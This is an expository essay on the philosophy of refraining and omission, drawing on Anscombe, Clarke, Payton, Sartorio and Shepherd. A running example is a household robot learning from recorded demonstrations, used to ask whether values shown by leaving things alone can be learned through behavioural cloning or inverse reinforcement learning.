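# Refraining and restraint as intentional actions, and whether values can be learned from them

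## What is a refraining, and what does a demonstration record?

Refraining is intentionally not doing something. Philosophers of action study it because people express what they care about by holding off as well as by acting. It has also become a practical concern in robotics and artificial intelligence, where engineers teach machines by recording what people do. A machine that learns from recorded movements may miss what a person expressed by refraining.

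A woman tidies her living room while a household robot records her. She carries cups to the kitchen and puts cushions back on the sofa, but she deliberately leaves her son's half-finished jigsaw on the table because he wants to finish it himself. The recording shows her hands moving cups and cushions. It would show the same movements if she had never noticed the jigsaw, or if she had noticed it and did not care what became of it. A friend of the family could probably guess which of these is true, but a machine that has only the recording would find it harder. How much harder depends on what her not touching the jigsaw consists of and on what such a recording contains.

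### Four ways of not doing something

The term "mere not-doing" covers everything a person does not do, including things she could not have done and things she never thought of doing. Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, begins by noting that while she writes she is not going to the gym, taking the rubbish out or stealing the neighbour's car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of not flying over the moon.

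An omission is narrower. The person could have done the thing, and she was under some expectation or duty to do it, meant to do it, or chose not to. In *Negative Agency*, Clarke gives the example of someone who intends to stop for milk on the way home and forgets. He says that a person unwittingly omits to do something if she ought to do it at a certain time, has the ability and opportunity, believes that she can, does not do it, and is not aware that she is not doing it. Clarke points out that not every unwitting omission meets these conditions, since people also forget things they had planned but had no duty to do. The conditions also don't require her to be doing anything else in the meantime, so she could be asleep.

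Refraining involves an intention not to act. In Clarke's example, a person looks at an open box of chocolates, decides not to take one, and leaves her arms hanging at her sides. She knows she could take one. Her intention not to take one keeps her from doing so, and she remains free to change her mind. Philosophers dispute whether a refraining like hers is an event or only the absence of one, but few would deny that she exercises her agency in it.

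The Stanford Encyclopedia has a pair of cases that sets unwitting omission and refraining side by side. One university teacher misses her class because her alarm did not go off. Another stays away in protest at salary cuts. The students find the same empty lectern on both mornings, and only the second teacher has refrained from teaching. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call hers an intentional omission and keep "refraining" partly separate: someone who holds back from striking an opponent refrains, but it sounds wrong to say that she omitted to strike him, because nobody supposed that she should. The difference lies in what other people expected of her. Since both are cases of intentionally not doing something, "refraining" can serve for both.)

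A refraining can also last for years. Clarke has not smoked for two decades. He may have needed his resolution at first, but now nothing tempts him, and he spends long stretches asleep. He still thinks any credit he deserves is for the whole period, not just for the times someone offered him a cigarette. When a lasting pattern like this expresses something the person cares about, such as his health, it is restraint.

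Any of these could be true of the woman and the jigsaw. If she never saw it and nobody expected her to deal with it, leaving it there was a mere not-doing. If she had promised to box it up before guests arrived and then forgot, it was an omission. If she saw it, thought of her son and let it be, she refrained. And if she has worked around it every evening for a fortnight, and treats his drawings the same way, the recorded evening is a small part of her restraint.

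### Intentional under a description

We can know that she refrained from touching the jigsaw without knowing what she was trying to do. This is because, as the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957), the same conduct has many true descriptions and may be intentional under one and unintentional under another. In a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, she gives the example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

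In Anscombe's most famous case, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source and told the man about it. The people in the house lead a murderous state, and the poisoner has calculated that better men will take power once they are dead. The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water and poisoning the household. He is also contracting certain muscles, casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm.

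Anscombe asks him "Why?" to find out which of these descriptions he acts under intentionally. She is asking for his reason, which Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes from a cause. A blown fuse may explain why the lights went out, and needing more coffee may explain why a man suddenly left a lecture, but only the man has a reason of the relevant kind.

If someone asks the man in Anscombe's example why he is moving his arm, he answers that he is doing it to pump water. Asked why he is pumping, he says it is to poison the household, and asked why he is doing that, he says it is to bring good men to power. Each of the first two answers gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and he acts intentionally under all of these descriptions. The last answer gives his further aim, which lies in the future. But if someone asks why he is beating out that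 rhythm, he may say that he did not know he was. In saying so, he denies that the question applies, and Anscombe concludes that he does not beat out the rhythm intentionally, although he does produce it. If he instead answers "for no particular reason", he accepts that the question applies and says there is little to tell.

In one of Anscombe's variations, the man knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His arm moves just as before, but his answer gives no reason for poisoning anybody, so it falls outside the range of answers by which she defines intentional action. (She then asks, reasonably, whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so.) The case matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to learn from watching, because two men could make identical movements at the same pump and differ in what they intend.

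One objection to her test comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies, with no idea whether he is succeeding. If he succeeds, he seems to have made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was making them. Speaks thinks that such cases, together with others, show that the test fails to distinguish intentional actions from other actions. They are much weaker objections to the thesis about descriptions, which Davidson adopted from Anscombe. In his account, someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar has performed one action, but has not alerted the burglar intentionally.

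The thesis also applies to the living-room example. Anscombe counts "I am not going to ..." among the ways of expressing an intention, and it makes sense to ask "Why?" about things left undone. If we ask why the woman is leaving the jigsaw on the table, the answer is that her son wants to finish it. If we ask why she is leaving the table with no room for a tray, the answer may be that she had not realised she was. Both descriptions are true of the same stretch of not touching the jigsaw, but she refrains only under the first.

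A bystander would find it harder to tell what the woman is doing than what the man at the pump is doing. Anscombe observed that a bystander can usually say straight off what somebody is doing, and she held that an inquiry into intention should look first at what physically takes place. Someone watching the man can tell at least that he is pumping water, but when someone refrains, there may be nothing distinctive to see. Kärki warns that outside observers easily mistake intentional omissions for passivity, and that sometimes only the agent knows that one is going on. In another of Anscombe's examples, a detective follows a shopper and writes down everything he buys. Anscombe used this to compare the detective's list with the shopper's own, but it also shows why a refraining is easy to miss, because the detective's list would be the same whether the shopper passed the biscuits on purpose or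 never looked at that shelf.

### What the robot has to learn from

The household robot is in the detective's position, and its list is what roboticists call a demonstration: a recorded sequence of situations and of the actions that a person took in them, which engineers use to teach a machine. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes such a sequence as

τ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_T),

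where each x is a situation (roboticists say "state") and each u is the action taken in it, together with a note of the context, such as the task. The living room with a cup on the armrest is x₀. Her hand closing on the cup is u₀. The room with the cup in her hand is x₁, and so on until the room is tidy. Some recordings keep less. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, also covers demonstrations that consist of successive situations alone, from which the learner has to make do without any record of the actions. And engineers sometimes delete the idle moments before training begins.

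Demonstrations are good at capturing things that people find hard to put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Her grip is something her fingers do, so suitable sensors can record it when she lifts the cup. The jigsaw is also in the record, but it stays in the same place in x₀ and every later situation, and no action in the sequence involves it.

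There are two main ways of learning from such a record. Behavioural cloning trains a system to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. It is ordinary supervised learning, the same method that trains a program to label photographs from labelled examples, except that the inputs are situations and the labels are actions. *Physical AI* gives the usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system assigned to the action the person took. If the system gave her reach for the cup a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the total error, while a probability of 0.1 would add about 2.3. Training adjusts the system to make the total as low as possible.

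A system trained in this way would quite likely leave the jigsaw alone in that living room. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so raising the probability of reaching for the cup lowers the combined probability of everything else. The error measure does not treat dismantling the jigsaw as worse than clapping her hands or sitting down on the floor, since she did none of these at that moment. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the data show the right action for each situation. The second assumption is fragile once the situation changes. *Learning from Observation* explains that a cloned system that makes one wrong prediction can drift into situations that the demonstrations never covered. A jigsaw on the floor, in the path of the vacuum cleaner, might be such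 a situation.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour which reward function, or score for outcomes, a person seems to be maximising, and then searches for behaviour that would score highly. A reward function could include a penalty for disturbing the jigsaw, but the recorded evening may fit several reward functions equally well. One might give a point for every cup in the kitchen and every cushion on the sofa, and ignore the jigsaw. Another might give the same points but subtract a hundred if anyone moves the jigsaw. As long as moving it takes a little effort and earns nothing, the best course under either function is what the woman did: carry the cups, straighten the cushions and leave the table as it is.

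The two reward functions lead to different behavior when somebody asks the robot to clear the table for dinner. Under the one with the penalty, the robot has a strong reason to look for another way or to leave the table alone. Under the other, it does well by sweeping several hundred jigsaw pieces into a box. In machine learning, a side effect is a change that a system makes to its surroundings and that its task did not call for, such as knocking over a lamp on the way to the kitchen. The jigsaw is a less clear case because somebody has to decide whether "clear the table" called for breaking it up. The person who gave the instruction may never have thought about it, though her son would be sure that it did not.

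On the evening when the robot recorded her, the woman showed, in her way, what would have settled the matter, and she did so without doing anything. If a person's value shows mainly in what they leave alone, what in the recording is evidence of it?

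## Are refrainings actions, or only absences of action?

The woman left the jigsaw on the table for a reason, so leaving it there seems to be something she did. But a list of what she did that evening would include the cups and cushions and leave out the jigsaw. Before we look for evidence of her refraining in a recording, it helps to know whether a recording could contain a refraining.

Payton (2021), in *The Problem of Negative Action*, a chapter of his book *Negative Actions*, describes the difficulty as a conflict between three plausible thoughts. As Hornett's review of Payton's book lays them out, they are roughly these:

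- Anyone who refrains from something is acting.
- Whenever someone acts, there is an event that is their action.
- Someone can refrain from something without there being any event that is their refraining.

At least one has to go, because if refraining is acting and every action is an event, then every refraining is an event.

Refraining looks like acting because people do it on purpose and for reasons, and can control whether they do it. The view that actions are events owes a lot to Davidson, who based it partly on how adverbs work. If Alice kissed Beth tenderly in the kitchen, it follows that Alice kissed Beth in the kitchen, and that Alice kissed Beth. Davidson could easily explain why. On his account, the original sentence describes an event, a kissing, that was tender and happened in the kitchen, so we can drop either or both of those details and the rest is still true.

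"Alice omitted to kiss Beth" seems to mean only that there was no event of Alice's kissing Beth. Payton calls this reading Deflationism and thinks that many philosophers hold it without saying so. In *The logical form of negative action sentences*, Payton (2016) described a growing consensus that omissions and refrainings are absences of events. He thought this view had a serious drawback, since its supporters must either deny that people exercise their agency by refraining or give up explaining agency in terms of events.

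Some philosophers accept that some actions are not events. *Omissions and Other Acts* (1985), a Princeton dissertation, argues that people do act by omitting, but that many such acts are not events consisting of bodily movements, so a theory built around events cannot cover them. Most of the debate since then, though, has been between philosophers who think they can identify an event in these cases and those who think there is often none.

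### Looking for the event

The simplest way to count a refraining as an action is to say that it is an ordinary action under a negative description. For example, "staying at home" and "not going out" can describe the same action. Davidson accepted this view for a limited range of cases, and he wanted a notion of bodily movement broad enough to include standing fast.

According to Clarke, the philosopher Michael Smith counts any position of the body as a bodily movement, including keeping still. An intentional omission is a movement in this wide sense that the person's desires and beliefs cause in the right way, and that she knows how to make without working it out from something else she knows how to do. When someone decides against a chocolate, her refraining is whatever her arm does instead of moving towards the box. Smith argues that she can refrain in no other way, because she can only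 keep her arm from going to the box by making sure it is somewhere else. If he is right, one theory covers everything people do and everything they intentionally leave undone.

Payton also identifies refrainings with events, but for him a refraining is whatever event ensures that the person does not do the thing. If Alice keeps herself from being rude to Charlie by biting her tongue, biting her tongue is her refraining. If she omits to kiss Beth because she is standing there a nervous wreck, her standing there is the omission. Hornett adds that, on Payton's view, if he had forgotten to review Payton's book and gone swimming off the coast of Italy, his swim would have been his omission.

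Payton's case for this rests largely on language. He follows the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine in holding that we are committed to the existence of whatever our true sentences say there is. He then reads "Alice omitted to kiss Beth" as

there is an event e, with Alice as its agent, and e ensures that there is no event e* that is a kissing of Beth by Alice.

Payton's reading has an advantage when the sentence includes an adverb, as in "Alice intentionally omitted to kiss Beth". If the sentence only denies that a kissing took place, it is unclear what "intentionally" describes, since there was no kissing for it to describe. On Payton's reading, it can describe the event e. Payton also keeps what the deflationist gets right. If Alice did not kiss Beth at all, it follows that she did not kiss her in the kitchen. Payton's formula preserves this inference because it still contains the words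 "there is no event". A simpler formula, on which Alice performed an event of the special kind "refraining from kissing", does not preserve it.

Payton's view has an odd result in the living-room example. While the woman carries two cups to the sink, doing so presumably ensures that she is not dismantling the jigsaw, so at that moment her refraining is a walk to the kitchen. A minute later, her refraining is plumping a cushion. This result may be merely odd, since the view does not require refrainings to look distinctive.

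Silver (2018), in *Omissions as Events and Actions*, defends a separate view on which omissions are both events and actions. He offers it as an answer to three objections that have put most philosophers off: that omissions would be peculiarly negative things, that it is unclear where they happen, and that they would cause too much. Hornett's swim illustrates the problem of location, since one could argue that the omission happened in the sea or at the desk where the book lay unread. The third objection arises when a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, because everyone else on earth also failed to water it. If each of those failures is an event that could have killed the plant, its death had several billion causes.

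### Clarke's cases

Clarke thinks the identity view is right about some refrainings and wrong about most. Four of his cases show how he distinguishes the two.

A mime stands on a pavement, frozen in mid-gesture, and for many minutes refrains from moving noticeably. This takes effort. She monitors herself and makes small adjustments to the tension in her muscles. Clarke thinks there is a good case for saying that her refraining from moving simply is her holding the pose. The two happen at the same time and place, they are equally difficult, and they have the same causes and effects. It is hard to see what else we could want before calling them one thing. (Not everyone agrees even here. Mossel (2008), in an article also called *Negative actions*, argues that refraining may require effort but never includes the effort it requires. The mime's exertion would then be what makes her refraining possible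 and no part of the refraining.)

By contrast, the arms of the person looking at the chocolates were already hanging at her sides before she decided not to take one, and gravity keeps them there afterwards. Gravity also keeps the chocolates in the box, and nobody would say that she performs an act of keeping the chocolates from moving towards her. Clarke sees no more reason to say that she performs an act of keeping her arms from moving towards the chocolates.

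Smith would answer that the position of the person's arms is under her control, because it depends on what she wants and believes. Clarke grants this but points out that the position of the chocolates is under her control in the same sense, since she could move them if she liked. Something can be under a person's control without her controlling it. For example, most people can speed up or slow down their breathing at will, but usually don't.

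We also can't rescue the identity view by saying that her decision was the refraining, because she might decide against a chocolate and then take one after all. And people often refrain without deciding anything, like a walker who sees a snake on the path and immediately intends not to take another step.

Clarke's argument is more damaging to Smith than to Payton. Payton requires only that some event ensure that the person refraining takes no chocolate, not that she hold her arms back, and he counts staying still as such an event. Hornett objects that, on one plausible view, events are changes, and nothing has to change when someone refrains. He imagines refraining from another chocolate while he just sits watching television. Payton needs a different view of events to count this sitting as one, for example that an event is something's having a property at a time, such as a man's being seated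 at nine o'clock. Hornett notes that this view is popular but controversial, and that Payton had presented his theory as merely compatible with it.

If the person with the chocolates doubts her self-control, she might push her hands into her pockets or clasp them behind her back. Clarke, following the philosopher Bruce Vermazen, calls this displacement refraining, which means performing one action to prevent oneself from performing another. Here there is an action to identify, and Smith's theory fits it well. But putting her hands in her pockets is displacement refraining only if she thinks of it as a way to keep them off the chocolates. Doing it because her hands are cold would not count.

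The woman in the living room could do something similar. Suppose she likes jigsaws and has spotted where a piece of sky goes. She picks up the laundry basket, which needs both hands, to keep herself from putting the piece in. Carrying the basket is then a displacement refraining. On another evening she might carry the same basket because the washing needs doing, and then carrying it would not be a refraining.

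Clarke uses the case of a doctor to argue that an omission need not be identical with what the person does instead. A patient dies because nobody gives him a life-saving injection, while the doctor who should have given it is dining at a restaurant. If her omission were identical with her dining, his death would have to be a result of her dining, and Clarke argues that it need not be. Had she not been dining, she might have been dancing, and the patient would still have died. His death would be a result of her omission even if she had been so far away that nothing she did there could have affected him before he died, since no influence travels faster than light.

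Clarke uses this case against Payton's weaker 2018 version of the identity view. On that version, every omission is a bodily movement in the wide sense, but not every such movement is an action, so the view can cover people who omit things while asleep. Clarke replies that this version loses the appeal of the identity view, which was to explain why omissions belong to our agency by showing that they have the same kind of cause as actions. If the doctor forgot about her patient, nothing about the cause of her dining makes it an exercise of agency with respect to the injection, and the dining counts against her only because she should have been somewhere else.

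The last case is Clarke's own twenty years without smoking. He finds it even less plausible here that his refraining is some particular thing or sum of things. A defender of the identity view could reply that an event can be large and scattered, as a war is. But a war excludes most of what happens while it lasts. If Clarke's refraining consists of whatever ensured at each moment that he was not smoking, it will be hard to exclude his lectures, breakfasts and sleep.

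### If a refraining is often nothing

Clarke concludes that in many cases nothing exists that is the refraining. It can still be true that someone refrains, just as it can be true that there is no milk in the fridge without the fridge containing a thing that is the absence of milk. He thinks the person at the chocolate box refrains if she could take a chocolate and knows it, her intention keeps her from taking one while leaving her in control, and she is aware of not taking one. None of these conditions refers to an event that is her refraining.

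On this view, refraining is not always acting. Clarke thinks it is a mistake to expect one theory to fit every exercise of agency. He argues that refrainings still belong with actions because reasons bear on both, both can reflect a person's character, and people can deserve credit or blame for either.

Clarke still has to explain why we talk as if omissions were things, for instance by counting them. According to Nelkin and Rickless's review of his book *Omissions*, he can replace "that was my second omission to turn out the lights this month" with the claim that there were two occasions this month on which he omitted to turn out the lights, which counts occasions rather than omissions. He treats talk of consequences similarly. When we say that his wife's disappointment resulted from his forgetting the milk, we mean that she would not have been disappointed if he had kept his mind on what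 he needed to do. In the same way, the patient's death can be a result of the doctor's omission even if no event at the restaurant caused it.

Clarke and Payton probably differ mainly on whether such replacements are good enough. Someone who agrees with Quine that we can learn what exists from true sentences will want a systematic account of what those sentences mean. Payton has one, while Clarke offers paraphrases case by case. Someone who thinks language is a poor guide to what exists will be less troubled by Clarke's lack of a system, and may find it stranger that failing to write a review could be the same thing as going for a swim.

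Nelkin and Rickless also find it unsatisfying that, on the mixed view, some omissions are actions while others are nothing at all, since one would expect all omissions to have something in common. They dispute one of Clarke's arguments for that view, that to omit to move just is to hold still. They reply that a very relaxed person may omit to hold still and yet not move. If such cases work, they favour treating all omissions as absences, including the mime's.

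Nelkin and Rickless also object to one of Clarke's arguments against the identity view. A child may find it difficult to hold still but easy not to leap and shout. Two things that differ in any respect cannot be identical, so Clarke infers that her not leaping is not her holding still. But if her not leaping is nothing, Nelkin and Rickless ask, how can it be easy? This does seem to undermine that argument. It does not affect the one about the chocolates, because there Clarke only asks whether the person performs any act of keeping her arms where they are.

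### Two formulas for refraining

Logicians have the same disagreement. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright needed an account of refraining for his work on the logic of obligation. In *Norm and Action*, he distinguished acting from being able to act, which let him treat forbearance as a category of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* compares his account with another that many logicians accept.

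Let p stand for "the jigsaw is in its box". BAp means that the woman brings it about that p, ABp means that she is able to bring it about that p, and ~ means "not". On von Wright's account, to refrain is to be able to do something and not do it:

RFp = ~BAp & ABp.

On the alternative, she refrains if she brings it about that she does not bring it about that p:

RFp = BA~BAp.

Both accounts distinguish refraining from merely not doing something. For example, nobody brings it about that it is either raining or not raining, because that is true whatever anyone does. Nobody refrains from bringing it about either, on von Wright's account because nobody is able to bring it about, and on the other account because nobody's conduct is responsible for their not bringing it about.

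Refraining can be defined as being able to do something and not doing it, or as bringing it about that one does not do it. In some formal systems these definitions can be proved equivalent, and the encyclopedia gives an informal argument for why. If someone is able to box up a jigsaw and doesn't, she brings about something else instead, and in doing so brings it about that she doesn't box it up. Conversely, if she brings it about that she doesn't box it up, she must have been able to box it up.

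Outside those systems, the two accounts can give different answers. Suppose that after tidying, the woman sits on the sofa and does nothing for five minutes. She could box up the jigsaw and does not, so she refrains on von Wright's account. On the alternative, whether she refrains depends on whether she brings it about that she does not box it up. Payton could say that she does, since her sitting there ensures it. Clarke would say that she need not be bringing anything about. He denies the informal argument's assumption that there is always something she does in place of boxing it up. The systems in which the formulas are equivalent can avoid the question by treating whatever a person does at a given moment, including idling, as a choice among her options.

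The two accounts can also conflict in the opposite way. Suppose that at eight o'clock she locks the living-room door and posts the key through a neighbour's letterbox, so that she won't be tempted to tidy the jigsaw away. At nine she has brought it about that she is not boxing it up, but she is no longer able to box it up. If ability means ability at nine, she has stopped refraining on von Wright's account but is still refraining on the other. Mossel's condition is weaker, requiring only that it is, or was, in a person's power to do what she refrains from doing.

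Neither formula mentions what the agent intends. A woman who could have boxed up the jigsaw but never noticed it passes von Wright's test, and so does one who left it for her son. The woman who never noticed it may also pass the other test, if carrying cups is enough to bring it about that she is not boxing up jigsaws. Both formulas therefore cover more than refraining in the sense of intentionally not doing something.

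### Does conduct divide into doing and not doing?

Sandis (2021), in *What is it to do nothing?*, doubts an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that we can tell which pieces of conduct are negative. He argues that neither actions nor even descriptions of them divide neatly into positive acts of doing and negative acts of omitting or refraining. He is drawn to an idea from the Bhagavad Gita, that all action contains inaction and vice versa. His main target is moral theory, where much depends on whether someone did harm or merely allowed it.

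The jigsaw example gives his doubt some support. "She left it alone", which sounds negative, and "she kept it safe for him", which sounds positive, may both describe the same evening. And if she had wiped the table up to the edge of the puzzle, stopping there would have been part of how she wiped, and it would be artificial to classify it separately as something she didn't do.

Still, this doesn't rule out the chocolate case. The person standing with her arms at her sides may be breathing, listening to the conversation and doing other things without any of them being a way of leaving the chocolates alone. Sandis's point is most useful when someone is busy close to the thing she is leaving alone, because it suggests looking for the refraining in how she acts.

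### Where there is something to see

If Smith or Payton is right, a camera in the living room recorded the woman's refraining when it recorded her carrying cups and plumping cushions. But for Smith, those movements are a refraining because certain desires and beliefs caused them, and the recording doesn't show those causes. Someone could therefore watch the whole refraining without recognizing it as one.

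Payton thinks that perception supports his view that omissions are events. We say things like "Charlie saw Alice omit to kiss Beth", and if her omission was an event, we can say what Charlie saw. Hornett (2024), in *See what I didn't do there?*, argues that perception instead gives us reason not to treat omissions as events. One reason for doubt is that, on Payton's view, a stranger on the platform who saw Alice standing there would also have seen her omission, even if he had no idea that a kiss was due. Payton could accept that and say the stranger failed to recognise it. A deflationist could say that Charlie saw *that* Alice did not kiss Beth, which the stranger could not have seen. On both accounts, Charlie can tell more than the stranger because he knows something about Alice and Beth.

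If Clarke is right, then on most evenings no part of the film is the woman's refraining. An observer could still look for effects of her intention. She might pick up the laundry basket to keep her hands busy, or reach for the piece of sky and draw back. Clarke mentions that an intention not to do something can also work by turning a person's attention to other matters, so an observer might notice her looking away. But these signs appear only if she is tempted. After a fortnight of working around the jigsaw, she may no more think of touching it than Clarke thinks of smoking, so an observer would see fewer signs of her restraint as it became more settled.

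## What makes a refraining intentional, and under which description?

Whether or not the woman's refraining is an event, it has to be intentional. This takes more than her intending not to touch the jigsaw and not touching it, because the two could match by luck. Suppose she decides to leave the jigsaw alone and faints a second later. For the next ten minutes she doesn't touch it, just as she intended, but only because she is unconscious. Her intention must be connected to her not touching it, and philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

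Many accounts of intentional refraining start from the causal theory of action, on which someone does a thing intentionally only if a relevant intention causes it in the right way. "In the right way" rules out cases where an intention achieves its aim by a fluke. In *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, Shepherd imagines Jerry, who intends to keep himself from grabbing Charlotte's hand by shoving his own hands into his pockets. The intention makes him shake so badly that he couldn't grab her hand if he tried. It has kept him from grabbing her hand, but not in the way he planned, so arguably he hasn't refrained intentionally.

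The causal theory works well for the mime, whose intention not to move guides the muscles that hold her still. It is harder to apply to someone who just leaves something undone. If this kind of refraining is only the absence of an action, the intention would have to cause an absence, and some philosophers doubt that absences can be caused.

### What keeps the bystander from jumping in?

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio concluded from such cases that a causal theory of refraining would have to be quite different. In her example, a bystander could jump into a pond and save a drowning child. The bystander, whom later discussions call Diana, thinks about it, chooses not to jump in, and eats an ice cream. Sartorio thinks Diana did not jump in because she omitted to form an intention to do so, whereas a causal theorist would expect the cause to be her intention not to jump in.

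Sartorio argues by analogy. The child died because Diana didn't jump in, not because she ate an ice cream instead. In the same way, Sartorio thinks, Diana stayed on the bank because she didn't form the intention to jump in. Her intention not to jump in was as irrelevant as the ice cream, since she would still have stayed on the bank if she had never made up her mind.

But someone on the far side of the pond who never saw the child also failed to form an intention to jump in, and he did not refrain from anything. Sartorio replies that Diana's omission to form the intention was itself intentional, because it was voluntary and came after she weighed the reasons, whereas the other person never considered jumping in.

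Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, objects that this explains one intentional omission by means of another. If the second needs a third to make it intentional, the explanation never ends, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why the first needed a second. Weighing the reasons isn't enough either. Shepherd says he often wonders, while watching basketball, whether to get a beer from the fridge, and sometimes gets distracted before deciding. He has thought about getting one and hasn't formed an intention to, but he didn't intentionally omit to form it. Refraining also doesn't always require weighing reasons, since the walker who sees a snake on the path stops without deliberating.

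Sartorio answered that the contrast between Diana and someone who never saw the child is surely clear. That is true, but the most obvious difference is that Diana decided not to jump in, and Sartorio's account gives that decision no causal role.

Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, defends causal theories in another way. Sartorio treats the intention Diana lacked and the intention she had as competing explanations, so that if one explains why she stayed on the bank, the other doesn't. Bacchini denies that they compete. Someone who omits to go to New York on Monday has to omit it in some particular way, perhaps by watching television in San Francisco or by going to London. Going to London is one way of not going to New York, much as being scarlet is one way of being red, but the two aren't identical, since there are many other ways of not going there. The light's being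 red and its being scarlet don't compete to explain why a driver stopped. If intending not to jump in is likewise one way of not intending to jump in, a causal theorist can keep Diana's intention as a cause even if Sartorio is right about the omission.

This answers Sartorio's argument without saying what makes a refraining intentional. Bacchini says that by jogging in the park he omits to work on his paper, fly to New Delhi, tile a bathroom floor and stick a stamp on a letter. Only the first omission is intentional, because it is the only one he intended. His answer may also fail in some unusual cases. Clarke points out that people can have intentions they are unaware of, so someone might refrain from doing something, and intend not to do it, while still having an unnoticed intention to do it. Since that person has both intentions, having the intention not to do it can't be a way of lacking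 the intention to do it.

### The chip in Diana's brain

Clarke avoids the problem of causing absences by holding that the intention need not cause the omission, as long as it causes some of what the person goes on to think and do. If Ann decides not to pick Bob up from the airport and plays the piano instead, her decision leads her to consider what else to do, which leads her to decide to play the piano. Sartorio objected that Ann's intention to play, not her intention to leave Bob at the airport, causes her playing. Clarke replies that both intentions belong to the same causal chain, with the intention to leave Bob at the airport coming earlier.

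Clarke argues for this requirement with a variation on the drowning case. Diana decides not to jump in. She then wonders what to do instead, forms an intention to walk over for a better view, and does so. But neuroscientists had earlier implanted a chip in her brain, and they happen to test it just after her decision, without knowing what it was. From then on, the chip causes everything she thinks and does, and her decision causes none of it. Clarke judges that she doesn't intentionally omit to save the child, because her intention not to jump in has no influence on what happens next, and it is a matter of luck that the chip didn't send her into the water.

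The chip has a flaw that becomes important later. It would have stayed inactive if Diana had just decided to jump into water.

Sartorio accepts that Diana's omission isn't intentional but offers three other explanations. One is that Diana's omitting to form the intention to jump in did not cause her to stay out of the water. Clarke replies that, because of the flaw, she would have jumped in if she had intended to, so her lack of that intention made a difference. If such omissions ever cause anything, it is hard to see why this one didn't.

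Another explanation is that Diana's intention not to jump in didn't cause the omission. Clarke welcomes this suggestion from Sartorio, since it would give intentions an even larger role than he had claimed. The last explanation is that Diana would have to intend, and carry out, some action incompatible with jumping in. Here Clarke refers to his own case, similar to that of the chocolates, in which someone reads a "wet paint" sign and refrains from touching the paint without doing anything they think of as incompatible with touching it.

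Clarke concedes that several explanations could be correct together and that perhaps no single example will settle the matter. He also says his view would be refuted by a case in which someone intentionally omits something without any relevant intention affecting what she goes on to think or do.

Shepherd thinks the requirement is too loose to explain anything. Suppose the woman's decision to leave the jigsaw alone makes her think of going for a jog. Her intention has then caused a thought, but it is unclear how a thought about jogging could help make her refraining intentional. Clarke could answer that the intention must keep her conduct in line with it. It might do so by holding off competing plans, but someone who is full and intends to eat no more cake may have no competing plans. It might also help her stay in control of what she does, but she can stay in control and still change her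 mind, so control doesn't guarantee that she does as she intended.

### What the intention would do

Shepherd proposes that the intention must cause a disposition not to do the thing. A vase is disposed to break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, someone who intends not to do something is disposed to turn it down if the question comes up, even if it never does.

Shepherd reaches this view through the example of Kevin, who normally wakes his wife from her nap at two o'clock. One day Kevin forms the intention not to wake her and goes for a jog. He returns at half past two to find her awake and angry. She accuses him of deliberately not waking her, and Shepherd thinks she is right, even though Kevin did not think "not now" at two o'clock. An intention to do something later has to become an intention to do it now before the person acts, but an intention not to do something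 later can be carried out without that step.

Kevin's intention still has effects. He comes to believe that he won't wake his wife, makes plans that fit this belief, such as jogging, and gains some new motivation not to wake her. If he had found himself at her door at two o'clock, these changes might have led him to turn round. In Shepherd's account, the disposition must come from such changes in what the person believes and wants. If a wizard read Kevin's mind and resolved to stop him from ever waking his wife, Kevin might in some sense be disposed not to wake her, but the disposition would come from the wizard's vigilance and not from the ordinary working of Kevin's intention.

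The disposition also doesn't have to take effect every time. A fragile vase may survive a soft knock, and Kevin may remember that his wife has a train to catch and wake her after all. It is enough that in some of the situations where the question of waking her arises, his intention is responsible for his not doing so.

In the chip case, Shepherd says that Diana doesn't refrain if the chip prevents her intention from disposing her not to jump in. In Clarke's slightly different version, the chip takes over after she has decided, when she may already have acquired the disposition. Somebody might object that she then meets Shepherd's condition without intentionally omitting anything. Shepherd isn't convinced, since there may be a short time during which she is properly disposed and stays out of the water. In any case, he offers the condition as necessary for refraining, not sufficient.

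His account fits the woman with the jigsaw well. Her intention may make no difference to how she moves on most evenings, but it would if a friend offered to help clear the table or she ran out of places to put the cups. Clarke's later description of refraining is close to this. He writes that an intention can turn a person's attention elsewhere, reduce her motivation to do a thing, or keep thoughts of doing it from arising, and he cites Shepherd for similar suggestions.

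Andrei Buckareff also defends a causal account, but he takes an exercise of agency to be a causal process and not just the outcome of one. Such a process can be an exercise of agency even if it leaves things as they were. According to Kärki (2024), in *Evaluating action possibilities*, Buckareff counts someone's intention, her acquiring it, and the outward part of what she does as parts of the exercise. He also warns against locating a refraining entirely in the mind, since we hold people to account for what they left undone and not just for their mental states.

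### Five conditions

Clarke's conditions for refraining, stated in full, are five, and he thinks that together they are enough for someone to refrain from doing something at a particular time:

1. She has the ability and the opportunity to do it then.
2. She believes that she can.
3. Shortly before that time, and at it, she intends not to do it then.
4. Her intention prevents her from doing it, without taking away her control over whether she does.
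5. She is aware that she isn't doing it.

Suppose the woman is clearing the table and is about to sweep the jigsaw pieces into their box when she remembers that her son wants to finish the puzzle. She knows she could box it up, but she now intends not to, and she stops because of that intention. She can still change her mind, and she is aware that she is leaving the puzzle there, so she meets all five conditions.

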